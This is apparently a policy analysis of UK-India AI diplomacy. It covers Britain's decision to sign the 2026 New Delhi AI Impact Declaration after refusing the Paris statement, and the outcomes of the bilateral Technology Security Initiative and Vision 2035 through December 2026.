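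The totals of endorsers differ mostly because they were counted on different dates. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives the initial total as 88, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by the 24th. The foreign ministry's list has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, which counts the two organisations twice.

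### Why Britain signed the second text

Set beside Britain's two objections from Paris, the New Delhi text does not look like an improvement.

| British objection | Paris statement | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Too little practical clarity on global governance | Cooperation to "promote coordination in global AI governance" | "Further international cooperation", "while respecting national sovereignty"; no use of the word "governance" |
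| Too little on national security | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Understanding "potential security aspects remains important"; no mention of national security |

The government does not seem to have explained the difference, so any explanation is an inference. A search of Hansard, the official record of Parliament, and of the government's summit announcements found no stated reason for endorsing the Declaration. When the House of Lords discussed global AI governance on 23 June 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, named the summit series among the forums where Britain works with partners. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), nobody asked her about the New Delhi text.

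The American endorsement is an obvious possible reason for Britain's change of position, since both governments refused to sign in Paris and then signed in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by researchers who attended, suggests that Washington could still accept the Declaration because its frameworks were voluntary. Every other G7 country endorsed it, so Britain would have been the only member to refuse. The US decision could therefore have influenced Britain in 2026 even if Downing Street's 2025 denials of American influence were true.

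The change in subject matter was more important than the weaker commitments, since the Paris statement was not binding either. Britain had complained that the Paris passage on global governance was unclear, and the New Delhi text had no such passage. Omitting the passage, rather than clarifying it, removed Britain's first objection but did not address its second.

British priorities may also have changed. The announcements for New Delhi concentrate on jobs, investment and public services. Starmer's government took both decisions, so a change of party cannot be the reason. But Downing Street had already spoken of balancing "opportunity and security" in Paris, and Twycross was still defending the refusal on security grounds in July 2025, so any change came in the following seven months. The Alignment Project suggests that the government still cared about severe risks and was working on them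 through its own institute, which would have made the wording of a declaration less important.

Ties with India gave Britain a reason not to embarrass its host. The government called collaboration with India "critical" to its ambitions in science and technology, and said British firms' business there brought in more than £47.5 billion in revenue. It also cited Vision 2035, the two countries' plan for their partnership. India's foreign ministry presented Lammy's visit as a way to strengthen the relationship, according to Lokmat Times' *UK Deputy PM David Lammy arrives in Delhi for AI Impact Summit* (2026). But good relations with a host were evidently not enough by themselves to secure Britain's agreement. Britain had refused to sign the text of the Paris summit, which India co-chaired and France hosted, even though Downing Street called France one of its closest partners in AI.

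The wording and the American endorsement together best explain Britain's decision to sign. The Declaration required very little of Britain and omitted the subject of its first complaint, while refusing to sign would have isolated it within the G7. Relations with India probably made signing more attractive. None of this explains why Britain accepted a text that covered national security less fully than it had wanted in Paris a year earlier.

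### Wider participation and severe risks

Supporters of the New Delhi summit point out that it was the first in the series held in a developing country, and that its Declaration is the only main text of the four summits that the United States, China, Russia and Britain all joined. Singh and colleagues argue that India showed that a country of the Global South could set the terms of a major technology negotiation. They value the summit's attention to affordable computing, skills and languages, because most countries will use AI that others have built. Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, also made voluntary commitments in New Delhi to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages. The second commitment fits what the network of testing institutes had agreed about checking models across languages.

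Critics argue that the summits were set up to deal with severe risks, but that the governments now had almost nothing to say about them together. The Brookings researchers described the New Delhi event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", although they found that its panels still discussed safety and testing. The Paris summit had drawn similar complaints. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke of a "missed opportunity" there, and some European officials told CSIS afterwards that they were considering asking for the series to end. Switzerland will nevertheless host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

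Both cases have merit, but the text hardly mentions AI's dangers, so its long list of endorsers is weak evidence of agreement on them. Work on severe risks has continued outside the summits, in the network of testing institutes and in projects such as Britain's. This shift matters more to India, which is outside the network, than to Britain. The Bletchley Park declaration and the ministers' text at Seoul had given India a say in what governments jointly recognised as dangerous, but the New Delhi text, which India oversaw as host, did not.

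## What the bilateral agreements did for the summits

India and Britain were working together on AI research before the first summit. Chemistry World reported that George Freeman, then the British science minister, and his Indian counterpart, Jitendra Singh, had signed an agreement that included funding for AI and machine learning. *The UK and India sign a new Technology Security Initiative*, an article by the British trade body techUK, also mentions two earlier UK-India working groups on responsible AI.

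India and the United Kingdom launched the Technology Security Initiative (TSI) on 24 July 2024, putting technology cooperation under their national security advisers. This was two months after the Seoul summit, so the TSI cannot explain what either government did there or at Bletchley Park. Any evidence of its influence has to come from the later summits in Paris and New Delhi.

### AI in the bilateral texts

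David Lammy, then foreign secretary, launched the TSI in New Delhi less than three weeks after Labour came to power. The new government wanted to "reset and relaunch" relations with India, mainly by restarting talks on a free trade agreement, according to ABC News' *India and UK launch tech initiative*. The TSI was therefore part of a wider effort focused on trade.

The UK-India Technology Security Initiative covers telecoms, critical minerals, semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and health technology, and advanced materials. The two countries' national security advisers set the priorities, and their deputies review progress every six months. As of May 2025, India had only one other technology arrangement run at this level, started with the United States in January 2023 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The AI work went to India's MeitY and Britain's DSIT, the ministries that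 also dealt with the summits, so their officials had a regular channel for discussing the summits.

In the UK government's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative factsheet* (2024), the two countries commit to working towards "safe, responsible, human-centric and trustworthy AI" and to making their governance frameworks more compatible. They welcome the outcomes of Bletchley Park and of India's GPAI summit. They agree to cooperate more closely in the G20, GPAI and the UN, and to set up a mechanism for exchanging policy on uses of AI.

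The most detailed plans in the passage are about bias in algorithms and include joint competitions to detect it, a platform for testing remedies and a conference. Two Indian and two British universities were to make recommendations for a joint Centre for Responsible AI. Britain had left bias off its planned agenda for Bletchley Park, so on this point the bilateral work was closer to India's concerns in 2023 than to Britain's.

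A year later, on 24 July 2025, the two governments issued a statement reviewing the TSI. *India, UK mark one year of Tech Security Initiative* (2025), an ANI report in The Tribune, lists a first UK-India conference on AI, held in Bengaluru that February, among the achievements. The two governments were still planning a joint AI centre. The report does not mention any of the AI summits.

On the same day, Modi and Starmer endorsed Vision 2035 in London, a ten-year plan for the whole relationship. The UK government's summary of the plan, *India-UK Vision 2035* (2025), lists AI, telecoms and critical minerals as the three technologies to focus on. Under the full text, published on the Indian prime minister's website, PMIndia, the joint centre is to promote "trusted real world AI innovations and widespread adoption". The centre was also meant to produce open-source tools for businesses in both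 countries. The foreign ministers review the plan once a year.

Starmer then visited Mumbai on 8 and 9 October 2025 with 125 business, university and cultural leaders. In the UK government's *India-UK Joint Statement* (2025), the two prime ministers welcomed the establishment of two centres under the TSI:

- The India-UK Joint Centre for AI works on health, climate, financial technology and engineering biology. The statement gives no budget for it, and neither does the list of outcomes on PMIndia.
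- The India-UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre works on telecoms, including AI for running networks, satellite links and cybersecurity. The two countries committed an initial £24 million to it over four years, according to the UK government's *India-UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre* (2025).

Neither Vision 2035 nor the October statement mentions the New Delhi summit or any other AI summit. India was already the confirmed host when the prime ministers endorsed both texts, and the summit was four months away when they met in Mumbai. The TSI factsheet does not mention the New Delhi summit either, but it came out before India had offered to host.

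### Language, promises and business

The Bletchley Declaration calls for AI that is safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and the first bilateral text, the TSI factsheet, uses the same four adjectives. They were already standard in international statements on AI, so they are weak evidence that the summit had much effect on the factsheet. The factsheet's explicit welcome for the outcomes of Bletchley Park is better evidence, although it takes up only half a sentence.

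The bilateral agreements left out the summits' more specific commitments. Two months before the TSI, India and Britain had both joined the ministers' statement at Seoul, which covered risk thresholds and outside testing of dangerous models. The TSI factsheet does not mention either subject, the Seoul summit or AI safety institutes. By 2025 the bilateral texts had dropped "safe" from their descriptions of AI, leaving "trusted" in Vision 2035 and "responsible and trustworthy" in the October statement. The New Delhi Declaration also avoided the word "safety". The bilateral texts could have influenced that choice, but a general turn towards promoting the use of AI would explain the wording of both.

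The two governments promised only once to support an AI forum that either of them led. In the TSI, they said they would ensure that India's chairmanship of GPAI in 2024 "delivers successful outcomes". Earlier that month, GPAI's members had agreed to merge its work with the OECD's, so they had already made the most important decision of that year. In 2025, Britain made no similar promise about the New Delhi summit.

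The omission matters because the October statement is otherwise full of mutual support. Britain backed India's claim to a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and the two leaders promised to work together in the Commonwealth and on maritime security. Vision 2035 names the bodies where the two countries would cooperate on standards for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. The two governments could easily have added a sentence about the AI summit. The leaders may have discussed it in private or left it to their technology ministries, but there is no sign that either prime minister treated it as part of the bilateral bargain.

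The summits were much more useful as occasions for business. On the opening day of the summit week in New Delhi, Narayan said in Bengaluru that the trade agreement provided a strong foundation for cooperation and that the summit would turn joint efforts into practical outcomes (Business Today's *Shared Values, Shared Focus* (2026)). According to the UK government, more than a thousand guests at the British High Commission's reception on 19 February could visit a kiosk explaining the agreement's benefits for businesses. In her speech, the High Commissioner, Lindy Cameron, said that Britain had started the global conversation at Bletchley Park and that the TSI was supporting new British and Indian inventions.

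Narayan reported the results to MPs in a debate on 28 April 2026, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative* (2026). The delegation to the summit had included 18 businesses and 13 universities, and three companies, Hexaware, Nagarro and CoRover, had promised to expand in Britain. He said that these commitments began with Starmer's visit to Mumbai, so the summit was a convenient place to conclude them. Universities used the week similarly. Imperial College London's *Imperial strengthens India partnerships at global AI summit* describes the college building research links through its Indian hub.

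Bilateral ties therefore affected who travelled to New Delhi and what they did there. The evidence that they affected the declaration is much thinner.

### The test in Paris

India and Britain joined the same texts at Bletchley Park and at the ministers' session in Seoul, before the Technology Security Initiative (TSI) existed. The Paris summit in February 2025 was the first after the TSI began, less than seven months earlier, and Britain refused to sign its statement even though India was co-chairing. This suggests that the TSI was not a means of coordinating the two governments' positions, since Paris was the obvious place to use it for that.

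But France was the host, so Britain's refusal was less of a slight to India than a refusal in New Delhi would have been. The TSI was also new, and its dialogue on global technology governance was mainly meant to align positions on technical standards and the running of the internet. Britain's decision shows that the TSI did not commit it to supporting India's summit diplomacy, but relations with India may still have mattered a year later, when India was the sole host.

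The refusal did no visible harm to the relationship either. The AI conference in Bengaluru took place in the same month, and five months later the two prime ministers met in London for the signing of the trade agreement. Both governments seem to have kept the summits and their bilateral business separate, so they could disagree in one without harming the other.

The New Delhi Declaration's mild wording and the American endorsement remain better explanations for Britain's signature than the trade agreement with India. Britain did have more at stake by February 2026, because the two countries had signed the trade agreement but it had not yet come into force. Both leaders had said in Mumbai that they wanted to ratify it as early as possible, so Britain might have signed the declaration partly to avoid friction. But no minister or document links the signature to the trade agreement. India also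 wanted the agreement and would have had little reason to put it at risk over a voluntary text.

### From the summit to December 2026

After New Delhi the relationship became more commercial. In April Jonathan Powell, then Britain's national security adviser, met his Indian counterpart, Ajit Doval, in Delhi to discuss the next phase of the TSI, according to Daily Excelsior's *India-UK tech partnership will secure supply chains, UK Parliament told*. Narayan told MPs they had agreed that it "must prioritise business engagement and growth".

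He also said the Joint Centre for AI had already delivered several projects, but he did not name them or say what they had cost. Dan Aldridge, the MP who had opened the debate, described the centre as something the governments had "agreed to establish". He saw it mainly as a way to advance AI in telecoms, which suggests that even an interested MP knew little about its work.

In June the Indian High Commissioner in London, P. Kumaran, discussed AI and the trade agreement with the senior civil servant at DSIT, according to IANS's *India, UK discuss advancing collaborations in AI, emerging technologies* (2026). The agreement came into force on 15 July 2026 (The New Indian Express, *India-UK free trade agreement comes into force*, 2026). The Hitavada's *Historic India-UK tradepact comes into force* (2026) reports that it reduces or removes duties on 99 per cent of Indian goods entering Britain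 and 90 per cent of British goods entering India. Piyush Goyal, India's commerce minister, expected the agreement to deepen cooperation in technology as well.

Narayan returned to India on 3 December for a five-day visit. On the day he arrived, the Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026) announced four pilot projects under the UK-India AI Adoption Accelerator, a scheme that matches British AI products with Indian companies willing to try them.

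Disseqt AI will work with CRED, an Indian financial technology company, to stress-test, monitor and govern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The other three pilots aim to cut costs in regulated industries, find revenue that companies have earned but not collected, and connect business software to AI models. Only the Disseqt project is close to the summits' safety agenda, because ministers at Seoul had worried about systems that evade human oversight. But it is a trial of a commercial product at one company rather than a government test of frontier models.

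The projects had reached very different stages by early December 2026.

| Project | Published funding | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK-India conference on AI | None given | Took place in Bengaluru, February 2025 |
| Connectivity and Innovation Centre | Initial £24 million from both countries over four years | Established October 2025, with AI in telecoms as one of three areas |
| Joint Centre for AI | None given | Established October 2025; several projects delivered, according to Narayan |
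| Four accelerator pilots | None given | Winners chosen; trials announced |
| Youth hackathon on AI tools for industry | Cash prizes, amount not given | Launched; applications open in 2027 |
| Cooperation on AI security | None | A British minister's stated wish |
| G20 technical standards for AI | None | A British proposal |

The £24 million is the only published sum for any of this AI work, and it also pays for research on satellites and cybersecurity.

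### AI security and the G20

Narayan named AI security as one of three priorities when he spoke to ANI at a conference in Delhi that day. Webindia123's *UK, India focusing on semiconductor, AI security partnerships* (2026) reports that he thought the two countries trusted each other enough to do much more on it together. He described no existing project, and no joint work between the two countries' AI institutes is publicly known.

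Britain has made formal arrangements of this kind with other countries. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to track advanced models, study new risks and develop good practice for testing (UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026)). In October Britain and Canada renewed a similar partnership, with plans to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges (Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026)). Australia and Canada, unlike India, had belonged to the small group that backed the safety-testing statement at Bletchley Park.

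In more than two years, the TSI has produced no agreement on testing models. It might have been expected to narrow this gap, because Britain had explained the small group partly by long-standing security cooperation, and the TSI is a technology partnership run by the two countries' security advisers. One practical obstacle to an agreement is that Britain's AI Security Institute has no settled Indian counterpart to sign with. Another is that both governments have chosen to put growth first.

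Narayan also proposed that the G20 agree technical standards that enforce limits on AI systems. He wanted to learn from India's 2023 presidency, and said that Burnham's insistence on human control matched the Indian government's policy. Britain and India could then "lead the way" in building a wider understanding of the standards. The TSI had named the G20 as a place for the two countries to cooperate on AI, and Britain's presidency in 2027 will give it control of the agenda. The proposal goes further than the New Delhi Declaration, which contains no requirements for AI systems. So far it is only a British proposal. The ANI report quotes no Indian official supporting it, and Narayan did not say what the standards would require or who would check that companies met them.
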